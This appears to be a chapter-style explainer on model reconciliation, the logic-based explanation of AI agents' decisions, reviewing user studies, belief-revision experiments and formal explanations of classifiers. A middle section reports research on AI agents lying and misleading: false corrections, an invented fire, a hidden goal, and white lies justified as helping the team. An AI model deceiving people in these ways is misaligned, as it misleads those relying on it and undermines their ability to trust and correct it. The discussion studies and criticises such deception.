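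An agent that can't tell what a reader already knows can still leave out facts that the reader won't need. Bishop and colleagues also compared a report that included every fact with one that kept mainly the unfinished tasks and the locations needed to complete them. The shorter report saved about as much effort overall and considerably more per word.

No successor played the game, so all the savings are estimates. The researchers told the students to assume that the successor knew nothing about the game, which amounts to an empty KB_h. That is reasonable when a stranger takes over, but a colleague who works in the same ward every day would have to read through a lot of familiar information to find what has changed.

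## Do these explanations help people?

In these algorithms, an explanation succeeds when the person's knowledge base (KB_h), once updated, entails the conclusion. Experiments are needed to test whether the person then understands the conclusion, and researchers have run only a few. In the main ones, researchers give participants a faulty description of a task and correct it later. They therefore know what each participant is wrong about and don't have to estimate KB_h.

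### A truck that runs out of fuel

In 2022, Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people online and asked them to plan a delivery by truck. The instructions said the truck burns one gallon of fuel per mile. At that rate, the shortest plan is to drive straight to the destination. The truck actually burns two gallons per mile, so it would run out of fuel on the way unless it first refueled in another city.

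After participants had planned the direct trip, the researchers told them that the description contained errors. One group saw an animation of their own plan in which the truck ran out of fuel, next to text explaining the problem. The control group learned only which of their actions were wrong. Both groups then tried to correct their plans, this time without a button to test them.

Of the 35 people given the explanation, 32 (91%) produced a correct plan, compared with 9 of 37 (24%) in the control group. The people given the explanation also answered an average of 6 out of 8 comprehension questions correctly, but the control group has no score for comparison.

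A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The analysis leaves out 28 people, mainly those who couldn't make a valid initial plan or whose plan already included the refuelling stop. The remaining participants were probably better than average at planning, so the 91% may not hold for everyone. But the two groups lost similar numbers of people, 15 and 13, so the exclusions are unlikely to explain the gap.

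The experiment is good evidence that telling people the fact they are missing helps them. It can't show that the smallest update is better than a longer one, because the participants' description contained only one error, which made the smallest update the same as the complete list of differences. The researchers also didn't give anyone the whole corrected description to reread. They wrote the explanatory text by hand, so the experiment didn't test turning clauses into readable sentences.

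The participants also had little reason to resist the correction. They had believed the wrong figure for only a few minutes, and the same people who gave it to them withdrew it. Omar, who has heard elsewhere that the maintenance work is over, may be harder to convince.

### Judging a robot's route

In a 2019 study by Chakraborti and colleagues, 27 people played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. The commander stays outside a damaged building with a map that may be out of date, because rubble has blocked some paths and opened others. The robot proposes a route, and the commander must decide whether it is the best route or just one that works. Participants could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation they requested.

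When the robot proposed its own best route, it gave one of three kinds of explanation, chosen at random: the smallest complete set of corrections, every difference between the maps, or just enough corrections to show that the route works. People who asked for an explanation mostly judged the route correctly, whichever kind they got.

The most informative result came from the third kind, whose corrections on some maps showed that the route worked but did not rule out a shorter one. The route was the best available, but it didn't look that way on the partly corrected map, and participants rated it as merely workable. They seem to have reasoned from the map they were shown, as the theory assumes, instead of trusting that the robot had chosen well. Chakraborti and colleagues did not test whether the smallest explanation worked better or worse than the full list, and 27 people would be enough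 to detect only a large difference.

The theory was less accurate at predicting when people would want an explanation. About 40% of the time, participants didn't ask for one even though the robot's route was longer than necessary on their own map. When the route was already the best on their map, they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute the missing questions mainly to the limits of human reasoning, and the unnecessary ones to the scoring, which included a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route. The 5-point deduction for asking may also have discouraged some people. These rates are approximate because the 2018 preprint bases them on 447 cases, but 27 people with twelve maps each would produce only 324.

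If people outside the laboratory behave similarly, an agent that waits for questions, like the wheelchair-mounted robot arm, will miss many of the misunderstandings it could correct.

The preprint also suggests how much explanations can reduce the cost of a robot's route. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to the map. Routes that already looked best to the participants needed no corrections but had a cost of 16.

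### Text and pictures

Presentation can make the same correction easier or harder to understand. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) compared text alone with text accompanied by two kinds of picture. One showed trucks, planes and packages moving between places. The other showed each action in the plan with its preconditions and highlighted any unmet preconditions.

Participants planned a delivery using a description with one error. Some believed that planes can fly between any two places, when they can only fly between hubs. Others had the wrong starting location for the package. As in the truck experiment, they then received an explanation, answered questions about it and corrected their plans. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed the results of 170:

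| | Text | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 83 | 87 |
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 4.76 | 5.40 |
| Corrected their plan | 62.7% | 70.1% |
| Corrected their plan, among those with a computer science background | 58.5% | 80.0% |

The difference in comprehension is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the overall difference in corrected plans is not (p = 0.303). Kumar and colleagues expect a larger study to make the second difference significant too. This assumes that the true difference is as large as the one they measured, and even then they would need more than 600 people in each group for a good chance of detecting it. The measured difference is larger among people with a computer science background, but there were only 71 of them.

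About a third of all participants failed to correct their plan after hearing the right fact, even though they had all received a sufficient explanation by the formal criterion. Eleven of those who failed answered at least six of the seven questions correctly. Kumar and colleagues attribute these eleven failures to typing errors, but some of these people may have understood the correction without being able to work out a new plan from it.

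### Is the smallest update the best one?

Chakraborti and colleagues also studied how people explain things themselves. They gave students the true map, a route and a teammate's outdated map, and asked them to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal by marking changes on the outdated map. Twelve students got only these instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Another ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal.

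The researchers had expected the first group to leave out irrelevant details as well. They suggest that the students didn't bother because the complete lists were fairly short and there was no time limit. We learn less from the fact that the students explained routes by correcting the map, because the researchers had shown them how and asked them to.

Some students added things that a reconciling explanation doesn't contain, such as how the route's cost compared with that of other routes, or why a particular alternative was worse. Others left out corrections that the teammate could infer. For example, anyone who has seen the robot get through a corridor can work out that no rubble blocks it. An algorithm could leave out these corrections too by adding "the robot got through" to KB_h before it searches for an update.

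Explainers may not choose to say what listeners need. The evidence on listeners comes from neighbouring fields, and it mostly favours short explanations. Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, consider programs that coordinate decisions such as meeting times. Suppose a user asks why a meeting isn't at another time. The current time has a cost of 2, while the alternative would cost one colleague 2 and another colleague 3. The second colleague's cost alone is higher than 2, so the program can leave the first colleague out of the explanation. In a user study, people preferred shorter explanations, but that doesn't establish that they understood them better.

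*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) measured understanding more directly, in six experiments with 100 people each. According to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), explanations with more rules and terms led to less accurate answers, slower responses and lower ratings.

An explanation can also be too short. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), participants saw extracts from film reviews and guessed whether a program had classified each review as positive or negative. When the extracts contained the 10% of the text that was supposed to matter most, participants were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen text. Accuracy only started to level off when the extracts contained about 40% of the text.

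This result doesn't transfer directly to model reconciliation. A tenth of a review may not contain enough information to settle the question, while the smallest update always does if KB_h is accurate. But if the agent overestimates what someone knows, its update can also leave out information they need.

None of these experiments gave people several false beliefs and tested whether they understood the smallest update better than the full list of corrections. The claim that the smallest update is best for the listener therefore rests on general findings about the length of explanations.

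People may also value two updates of the same size differently. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) examined how much importance people attach to kinds of correction that the theory treats as equivalent, and found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a reason to study how an agent should choose between equally small explanations.

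The preference for effects could matter even when there is no tie. In the generator example, the two clauses that establish optimality are a precondition and a frame axiom. Neither states the effect that the person doesn't know about, which is that switching the generator off completes the run. A solver could favour effect clauses by giving them lower weights, but a preference for hearing about effects doesn't show that they help people understand plans better.

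### What people give up

The algorithms also assume that people who learn something surprising give up as little as possible of what they believed. *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* tested this in three experiments with 62, 60 and 60 people. In one scenario, participants read that worried people find it difficult to concentrate and that Alice was worried. They then learned for certain that Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate. Giving up either the rule or the claim that Alice was worried would remove the contradiction.

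In the first experiment, participants explained nine contradictions of this kind in their own words. Of the 499 answers that the researchers could classify, 17% rejected the particular fact and 83% implied that a rule was false or had exceptions. For example, someone with good coping strategies may be able to concentrate despite being worried. In the second experiment, other participants received explanations like this one from a source described as trustworthy, and said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. Of the classifiable answers, 86% changed a rule or made broader changes.

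Gärdenfors's ranking, in which general laws usually outrank single facts, predicts that people would keep the rules and give up a fact instead. But the wording of the experiments encouraged people to change the rules. The question "Why did the neighbors not complain?" leads people to look for an exception, such as that the neighbors were on holiday, and every explanation in the second experiment was an exception. The rules were also loose generalisations about everyday life. People might keep a stricter rule, such as one about which corridors a robot can physically pass through.

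The paper calls a change to a rule "non-minimal" because a rule contains more information than a fact. A minimal correction set doesn't make this distinction, and neither does standard belief base revision, as the paper acknowledges.

A scenario with two rules is a better test. One rule is that struck matches produce light, and the other is that they produce smoke. Mary struck a match, but it produced neither. Denying that she struck it requires one change, while accepting that she did requires changing both rules. In scenarios of this type, 81% of answers in the first experiment and 86% in the second still fell into the non-minimal group.

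The third experiment counted changes directly. The researchers replaced each general rule with several specific ones, such as "if orange juice contains sugar, then orange juice gives Tom energy", and similar statements about cola and Sarah. Participants learned that the orange juice had not given Tom energy, and that a sugary drink may not give energy to someone with a metabolic disorder.

| Type of contradiction | Changes needed | Average number of changes | Answers with more changes than needed |
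|---|---|---|---|
| One general rule, which fails | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two general rules, one of which fails | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two general rules, both of which fail | at most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

Some of these extra changes are probably sensible. The paper counts how many changes the news about the orange juice requires, but participants also had the explanation. If a metabolic disorder stops Tom from getting energy from sugary drinks, they also have to give up the belief that cola gives him energy. That makes two changes, close to the average of 2.14, although the average doesn't show which beliefs people changed. On this reading, people look for a reason that explains the conflict and apply it wherever it is relevant. Their changes may be close to the minimum that the reason requires, even if the surprising fact alone requires fewer.

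In *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, an earlier report on this research, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024) call this goal "explanatory understanding" and contrast it with minimal change. They propose a revision operator that adds the explanation and then restores consistency by removing any set of statements, as long as the conclusion still follows. The operator allows the broad changes that participants made. But like the 2022 definition of reconciliation, it also allows a person to forget nearly everything else, so it doesn't predict which beliefs they will drop.

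These experiments show that it is risky for an agent to assume that a person gives up only the beliefs the solver selects. If the robot tells Omar that there is maintenance work in corridor A, it will record that he has given up one belief. But Omar may decide that whoever told him the work was finished is unreliable, and stop believing other things that person said. The experiments aren't evidence against short explanations, since the explanations in the second and third experiments were a single sentence each.

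The robot could prevent this by adding that the work started again this morning. Omar could then keep believing that the work finished yesterday and would know why he was wrong about today. An algorithm that minimises the update would leave out this fact, because it isn't needed to explain the robot's choice of corridor.

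## What if the agent is wrong, or tells only part of the truth?

Whenever Omar and the robot have disagreed so far, the robot has been right. Suppose instead that the maintenance work in corridor A did finish yesterday, and nobody has updated the robot's records. The two knowledge bases stay the same:

KB_a = { w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b }, KB_h = { ¬w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b } and φ = b.

The explanation is still ⟨{w}, {¬w}⟩, which means that Omar should start believing there is work and stop believing there is none. It satisfies the 2025 definition and leads Omar to a true conclusion, since the robot does take corridor B. But he has replaced a true belief with a false one, and he now thinks corridor A is impassable. If he manages deliveries, he may also send others by the longer route.

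The method can't detect this error because it compares the two knowledge bases only with each other, not with the corridor itself. In 2022, Vasileiou and colleagues justified assuming that KB_a is correct on the grounds that an agent has to explain from its own view of the problem. That describes the agent's position fairly, but it gives Omar no reason to trust the robot's records over his own information.

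*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025), a paper on a related kind of explanation, uses one set of formulas to describe what is true and another to describe what somebody believes. In its logic, an explanation replaces a false belief with a true one. Under that definition, w could not replace Omar's ¬w. But a robot can't apply the definition by itself, because it can judge what is true only from its records.

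The robot could avoid misleading Omar by saying "my records show work in corridor A". This statement is true and explains the robot's choice, and Omar can accept it without giving up ¬w. This answer is enough because Omar asked about the robot's behaviour. If he had asked whether corridor A is passable, he would still have to decide whether the records are right.

### True but selective

An explanation can also consist entirely of true statements and leave a person with a false belief that the agent knows about. Let s stand for "the lift in corridor B is out of order", and suppose Ruth thinks that the lift works:

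The agent's knowledge base is KB_a = { w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b, s }, the person's is KB_h = { w, ¬p ∨ b, ¬s }, and the conclusion to explain is φ = b.

The smallest update is { ¬w ∨ p }, from which Ruth learns that the work makes corridor A impassable. She can now conclude b, but she still believes ¬s. The earlier disagreement about the two blocks also remained after the explanation. It seemed harmless there, but here Ruth may take a heavy trolley down corridor B herself because of this belief.

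Leaving things out is often right, because redundant details distract people and add to their mental effort (*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, 2026). Whether the lift is redundant depends on what Ruth does next, and φ contains no information about that.

In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a case in which an omission causes trouble later. Dave asks a robot in a damaged building for a photo of the swimming pool, and wonders why it plans such a roundabout route. The robot tells him about rubble in two places, and once he adds that to his map, the robot's route is the best one on it. Later, Dave notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and seems to have opened a shortcut. The robot then has to tell him that the shortcut is blocked too.

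A minimally monotonic explanation, which stays complete whatever Dave learns later, would also have needed only two corrections, so the robot could have avoided the second conversation without making more corrections. This is a good reason to prefer monotonic explanations, but they protect only the conclusion. Ruth's update, for example, is already monotonic but does nothing about the lift.

The 2025 algorithm computes something more useful for Ruth, the disagreements that the explanation doesn't settle. These are the clauses that the algorithm sets aside at first and later puts back. Here, the only one is ¬s. The robot could add "we also disagree about the lift" and let Ruth decide whether to ask.

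Selective explanations are hard for an outsider to detect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) examined conversations in which people or language models tried to persuade somebody to choose a particular answer. Judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Persuaders misled people without also saying something false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, so a check for false statements would have caught nearly all the misleading conversations. But it would miss the robot's explanation to Ruth, because everything the robot told her was true.

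### Clauses the agent doesn't believe

Now suppose that a visitor knows only one thing about the robot, that it takes corridor B if there is a fire in corridor A (¬f ∨ b). There is no fire, and the robot knows this:

KB_a = { w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b, ¬f }, KB_h = { ¬f ∨ b } and φ = b.

The truthful update has three clauses. The false update {f} has one, doesn't contradict anything the visitor believes, and leads to the same conclusion. All the definitions of reconciliation exclude it, because f is not in KB_a. Without this restriction, a program that looked for the shortest message the visitor would accept would send {f}, falsely telling the visitor that there is a fire.

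Chakraborti and Kambhampati show that the planning version has the same weakness. In the pool example, the robot needs two true corrections to justify its route, but one false correction would be enough. It could say that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, which they call a lie of omission because it denies part of the robot's model. Or it could say that rubble blocks the door, which they call a lie of commission because it makes something up. They also define a "persuasion process" that drops the agent's own model, so an agent could justify a plan it knows is bad.

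Some researchers argue that lying is computationally harder than telling the truth. A truthful agent searches only the differences between the two models, while a lying agent can change anything in either. If each model has 100 features and they share 95, they differ in 10. The truthful agent then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible explanations, and the lying agent has up to 2²⁰⁰ by their estimate. However, the larger search space offers little protection when a short lie exists. The models have 105 distinct features between them, so an agent that tries single changes first would find a one-change lie within 105 tests, while finding a pair of true corrections could take 55.

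Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, use "lie" only for communicating information that the agent knows to be false. They also mention a broader usage, in which a minimal explanation is a lie by omission if it relies on the person's false beliefs to stay short. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an AI lie without referring to beliefs, because it is often unclear whether an AI system has any. It counts a false statement as a lie if it results from strong selection for the speaker's benefit and little or no pressure towards truth. A program that optimises for acceptance could lie in this sense even if it had no KB_a to compare its statements with.

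When KB_a does exist, requiring every addition to come from it is effective, and an outside program can check this clause by clause. The rule doesn't cover deceptive behaviour, though. In another version of the pool story, the robot takes the route Dave expects, straight over the rubble. Dave has no questions, so he never learns that the robot's real goal was to relax by the pool.

### Would people accept a white lie?

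Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people to imagine two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. In one group of 49, both teammates were human. A group of 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human teammate, and a group of 48 imagined having a robot as their own teammate. All of them rated how acceptable it would be to do the following:

- say that an area is already clear, so that the teammate searches somewhere else;
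- explain a route by saying that one door is blocked, which is false, instead of listing all the rubble;
- block the teammate's path, so that they have to unlock a door that the other one needs to use.

Opinions were divided, with most participants clearly for or clearly against. They judged the deception of a human much the same whether a human or a robot did the deceiving. *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?* (Guerini, Pianesi and Stock, 2014) also found no difference between human and machine persuaders. Participants were more tolerant of deceiving a robot, and about 60% approved of giving one the false explanation about the door. When they heard that the teammate would probably find out, approval for this white lie disappeared, except when the teammate was a robot.

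The book by Sreedharan and colleagues concludes from this research that lay people "seem to be open to the idea" of deception that is guaranteed to help the team. This overstates their support, because their answers were so divided. The questions also told people that the deception would work, and nobody in the study was deceived.

Participants also rated a short, accurate summary saying that the left and right parts of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map. The explainer had not planned the route by reasoning this way, but only 15% of the all-human group objected, and support was even higher in the groups with a robot. An accurate summary can be as short as a white lie and much more acceptable. The logical definitions usually exclude such summaries, just as they prevent the robot from telling Ruth that "corridor A is impassable". Allowing any statement that KB_a entails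 would permit the summary and still exclude the lie.

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), an earlier version of the study, Chakraborti notes that all the scenarios come from slightly modified versions of algorithms he had developed himself. The two researchers compare the problem to medicine, where doctors once routinely deceived patients for their own good. Support for this has fallen, and a placebo stops working when patients no longer trust the doctor. Courts have also ruled against doctors for withholding information. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon lost because he had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (ASU News, 2019) raises the case of a medical AI that hides cancer scan results from the doctor, who would then choose a treatment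 without them.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati advise designers to avoid deception unless they get people's consent in advance and show that it brings benefits over many interactions. They add that deception doesn't arise by accident in these planners, because somebody has to program it. They make an exception for leaving out information to keep an explanation short, which the standard method does by design.

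The book also makes the practical objection that an agent may tell a white lie, confident that it will help, when its sensors are faulty or its information is out of date. If things then go wrong, people will probably judge the agent more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake. For example, if the robot invents a fire to keep the visitor out of corridor A, and its records about the work are also wrong, the visitor has been misled twice and cannot discover either error from the explanation.

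### Letting the person answer back

Omar's case is different because he has information that could correct the robot. The robot should therefore tell him which belief it is asking him to give up. If it says only "there is work in corridor A", Omar may not realise that they disagree about whether the work has finished. If it says "you think the work has finished, but I think it hasn't", he can reply that he saw the workers leave. The 2025 explanation already contains this retraction, but disclosing it only helps if Omar can reply and the robot can respond.

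In dialectical reconciliation, Vasileiou and colleagues replace the single message with a dialogue. Neither side can see the other's knowledge base, but both can see everything said so far. An argument is a claim together with a consistent support for it, whose clauses are the premises. A counterargument is one whose premises contradict the other argument's premises. There are four permitted moves:

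| Move | Who can make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Query | the person | to ask about a premise the agent has used, if the person can't derive it and hasn't asked about it before |
| Support | the agent | to answer the query just made, with an argument it hasn't given before |
| Refute | either | to attack a premise or claim of the other side with a new counterargument |
| Understand | either | when no other move is available |

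The person starts by asking about the agent's conclusion, and the two then take turns. If the person can refute something, they do so before asking another question. Each can use the other's statements as premises for a refutation. The dialogue ends when the person says "understand", which doesn't mean they agree.

Vasileiou and colleagues give an abstract example with nine moves, which we can read as a conversation between the robot and a caretaker. The robot says it takes corridor B because there is work in corridor A and its package is urgent. The caretaker objects that corridor B is closed. The robot replies that the cleaners have reopened it. The caretaker asks how it knows, and the robot says the cleaners finished by eight and reopen the corridor when they finish. The caretaker answers that the cleaners started late and that, with the work in corridor A as well, they can't have finished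 by eight. The robot has no counterargument and says "understand". The caretaker has nothing to add and says the same.

The caretaker raised the final objection, but only the caretaker's knowledge base changes. In the published example, it gains all of the robot's premises, including that the cleaners finished by eight. To avoid a contradiction, it loses the belief that corridor B is closed and the rule behind that objection. The robot can quote the person's statements in a refutation, but no move lets it adopt one or withdraw a premise of its own. It also can't ask how the caretaker knows that the cleaners started late, because only the person can make a query.

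### What the proofs guarantee

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue ends. Both knowledge bases are finite, nobody can repeat a move, and the move "understand" is always available when no other move is.

They also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that the person's updated knowledge base entails everything the person asked about. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the update adds the agent's arguments and removes whatever conflicts with them. It therefore produces those conclusions however good the person's objections were. In the example, the robot's first argument would already have been enough to establish the opening conclusion.

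The rules also fail to exclude explanations that only repeat the claim. If the caretaker asks why the cleaners have reopened the corridor, and the robot's knowledge base contains the statement that they have, that statement counts as an argument for itself. The paper ranks arguments with fewer premises higher, so the robot should choose this one over the real reason, although in the worked example it gives the real reason.

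The framework defines the person's knowledge base as what the person thinks the agent knows, which may be nothing, and it makes more sense if we take that definition literally. Adding "the cleaners finished by eight" then means only that the caretaker has learned what the robot thinks. Omar could likewise learn that the robot believes w and still believe ¬w himself. A person can therefore understand a decision without agreeing with it. But on this reading, the framework has no separate place for what Omar believes about the corridor, and the robot still can't learn from him. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, a later paper from the same group, uses such dialogues to estimate people's beliefs, but a better estimate of Omar's beliefs doesn't correct the robot's own.

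A robot that could learn from Omar would need a rule for when to accept an objection. One simple option is to check its records or ask somebody else whenever it can't answer an objection. The wheelchair-mounted arm from the previous examples already accepts some corrections, such as that the microwave is open. But an agent that accepted every correction would just be assuming that the person is always right, instead of assuming that about itself.

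### What the dialogue experiments measured

The computational tests used random knowledge bases of 200 to 800,000 formulas, with different levels of conflict between the two sides. Vasileiou and colleagues measured understanding by how similar the person's knowledge base became to the agent's, averaging the overlap in formulas and in simple conclusions. For the largest knowledge bases with the most conflict, similarity rose by 67.6 percentage points with dialogue and 37.8 with a single explanation. These dialogues averaged 556 moves and took 863 seconds to compute. The researchers write that dialogue "consistently outperformed" the single explanation, but their results include two exceptions among the smaller knowledge bases.

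This measure favours dialogue because a longer exchange transfers more formulas, while a single explanation is chosen to transfer as few as possible. The score also rises when the person comes to agree with an agent that is wrong. In the caretaker example, dialogue gives a similarity of 0.90. The published figure for a single explanation is 0.50, but it should be about 0.56. The calculation leaves out one conclusion the caretaker can draw. After the single explanation, the caretaker still thinks that the cleaners did not finish by eight. If that is true, the single explanation has left the caretaker better informed than dialogue would, despite its lower score.

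In the user study, 97 people tried to find out why Roomie, a fictional home robot, had lost its internet connection. The scenario included an outdated app, an expired licence and a low battery. One group received a single explanation, and the other could choose from four questions to ask Roomie and stop at any time. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions:

| Group | People | Correct answers, out of 4 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
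|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| – asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| – asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The two main groups differ significantly, and the difference in comprehension is very large. But each question had four answers, so guessing at random would score 1 on average. A score of 0.30 suggests that the single explanation left out most of what the test covered, and that the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones. The study therefore shows that people learn more when they can ask for more information. To show that the dialogue itself helps, the researchers would need to give a third group all the same facts in one message. People also chose how many questions to ask, so those who asked more may have been more interested to begin with.

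Participants chose from prepared questions and had no information that Roomie lacked. The study did not test what happens when the person is right and the robot is wrong.

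## What does it offer for explaining learned systems?

The robot stores its reasons as clauses, so it can tell Ruth why it takes corridor B. A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output through long chains of arithmetic, and none of the numbers involved is a statement like "work makes the corridor impassable". Somebody has to supply a KB_a for the network before model reconciliation can explain its conclusion.

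One way to explain a learned system is to translate its arithmetic into logic. Researchers in formal explainability do this for classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several classes. Some of them, including Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva, also developed the algorithms for contradictory clauses that model reconciliation relies on, so the two methods have a lot in common.

### Explaining a classifier

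*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) starts from an input, a list of features with a value for each. The hard constraints, which must hold, are the classifier and the claim that it gives a different answer from the one it gave. The feature values are soft constraints, which can be dropped. Together these constraints are contradictory, so the solver can look for minimal unsatisfiable sets and minimal correction sets among the values.

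A minimal unsatisfiable set (MUS) is then an abductive explanation, which answers "why this?" It is a set of feature values that guarantees the answer whatever the other features are, and dropping any value would lose that guarantee. A minimal correction set (MCS) is a contrastive explanation, which answers "why not something else?" It is a minimal set of feature values that could alter the answer if they were free to change.

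Suppose a robot has learned to avoid a corridor when at least two of these statements are true:

- a: the camera sees a barrier;
- b: the laser scanner detects an obstacle;
- c: the corridor is dark.

Today a and b are true and the lights are on, so the answer is "avoid". The opposite answer requires at most one of the three to be true, which gives the hard clauses ¬a ∨ ¬b, ¬a ∨ ¬c and ¬b ∨ ¬c. The soft clauses are a, b and ¬c. The only MUS is {a, b}, which contradicts the first hard clause. The MCSes are {a} and {b}, because changing either value leaves only one of the three true. Changing ¬c alone does not change the answer.

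If all three statements were true, any two would guarantee the answer, so the abductive explanations would be {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. The contrastive explanations would be the same three pairs, since changing only one value would leave two true statements and the same answer. In both cases, the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones and vice versa. Ignatiev and colleagues use Reiter's result about conflicts and diagnoses to prove this for any classifier that logic can represent.

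### The missing listener

An abductive explanation is monolithic, so everyone who asks gets the same one. It also leaves out more than a monolithic explanation in the earlier sense. The hard clauses here describe the classifier rather than the person's beliefs, so the explanation omits the classifier even if the person knows nothing about it. If Ruth is told that the camera has detected a barrier and the scanner an obstacle, she can't conclude "avoid" unless she also knows the two-out-of-three rule. The robot could tell her this rule, but it couldn't usefully tell her the contents of a neural network. With a network, she would have to trust the solver's result that the two readings are enough.

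Adding a KB_h would change the explanations. If all three statements were true and Ruth could see that the corridor was dark, the solver could treat c as hard. Then a or b alone would be a sufficient update, provided she knows the rule or trusts the solver about it. Her beliefs about how the features are related would matter too. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) covers what happens when the solver has such background rules, and one of its examples has the same form as the robot's classifier. Suppose the lights are on only during maintenance work, when there is always a barrier that both the camera and the scanner detect. The rules are then c ∨ a and c ∨ b.

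| | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rules | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| With the rules | {a}, {b}, {¬c} | {a, b, ¬c} |

The rules let the solver ignore the case of a lit corridor with no barrier, which never occurs, so a single value is enough to determine the answer. The contrastive explanation gets longer because a lit corridor always has a barrier that both devices detect, so the readings can only change together. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, every abductive explanation found without the rules contains one that is sufficient with them, and every contrastive explanation found with the rules contains one that would have been enough without them.

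However, the explanation {¬c} is misleading. "The lights are on" now counts as a complete reason for avoiding the corridor, even though light is a reason against avoiding it in the classifier's own rule. The explanation works only because the lights are evidence of a barrier. Telling the receptionist that it is Tuesday has the same problem.

Yu and colleagues provide a partial remedy. After finding an explanation, their program removes the background rules one at a time and reports those the explanation needs. The last step of the reconciliation algorithm does the same for the person's beliefs. Someone who sees that "the lights are on" depends on a rule about maintenance work can judge whether to accept that rule.

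In the experiments, the rules came from the training data rather than from a listener. The program kept only rules with no exceptions in that data, and these were on average about 99% accurate on new cases. On census data, used to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000, the rules shortened the smallest abductive explanation of a small neural network from an average of 7.5 features to 3.0, but lengthened the smallest contrastive explanation from 1.4 to 2.2.

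The solver would treat a listener's rules in the same way, as long as they were true of the case at hand. Yu and colleagues require this, so their method has no step for retracting a false rule. If Ruth believed that a lit corridor never has a barrier, a version for real listeners would have to remove that belief first, because it contradicts today's readings.

Artificial intelligence researchers have long aimed to fit explanations to the listener. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* describes "deep explanations" in research on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. To give one, the program was supposed to work out what the user did and didn't know and answer accordingly. Research on formal explanations of classifiers has mostly focused on making the solver faster instead.

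### How large a model can be

The difficulty of computing explanations depends heavily on the kind of classifier. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that fast methods existed for decision trees and several other simple classifiers, but that the approach did not scale to neural networks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also describes efficient encodings for random forests and boosted trees, which combine the results of many decision trees.

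For neural networks, researchers usually settle for a weaker guarantee. In the corridor example, the features outside the explanation could take any value, but in an image, the pixels outside it may change only slightly, for instance by at most 2/255 of the full brightness range. An explanation is then a set of pixels such that, if they stay fixed, no such change to the other pixels alters the network's answer.

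Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, speed up the search with approximate bounds on the network's output. The bounds can show that a whole batch of pixels is irrelevant at once. An exact solver can then check the pixels that are left. They compared this with VeriX+, the best existing method, on networks that included a small one for handwritten digits and a deeper one for colour photographs:

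| Network | Method | Pixels in the explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 784 pixels | VeriX+ | 160 | 57 s |
| Digits, 784 pixels | FAME, then VeriX+ | 114 | 34 s |
| Photographs, 1,024 pixels | VeriX+ | no result | ran out of time or memory |
| Photographs, 1,024 pixels | FAME's repeated batch search | 548 | 32 min |

The network for photographs has only seven main layers. Its explanations contain more than half the image, and they may include irrelevant pixels because the approximate bounds can't rule them all out. A person learns little from an explanation that highlights most of the picture, although a few hundred highlighted pixels are easier to take in than a few hundred clauses, since they may form a recognisable shape.

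*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) presents a method that handles deeper image classifiers in under 70 seconds. One of these classifiers appears to have about 694,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in its largest version. Small language models have around a thousand times as many. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) states that the checks behind all provably minimal explanations "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". So nobody can compute a KB_a for the systems that most people now use by translating the whole network.

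### Letting a solver find the reasons

A designer can avoid this obstacle by having a symbolic program make the decision and using a language model only to talk to the user. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *TRACE-CS*, built such a system for planning a computer science degree. It spreads 120 credits over eight semesters, choosing from more than 200 courses. A student might ask, "Why not Data Structures in semester 6?" The system answers in five steps:

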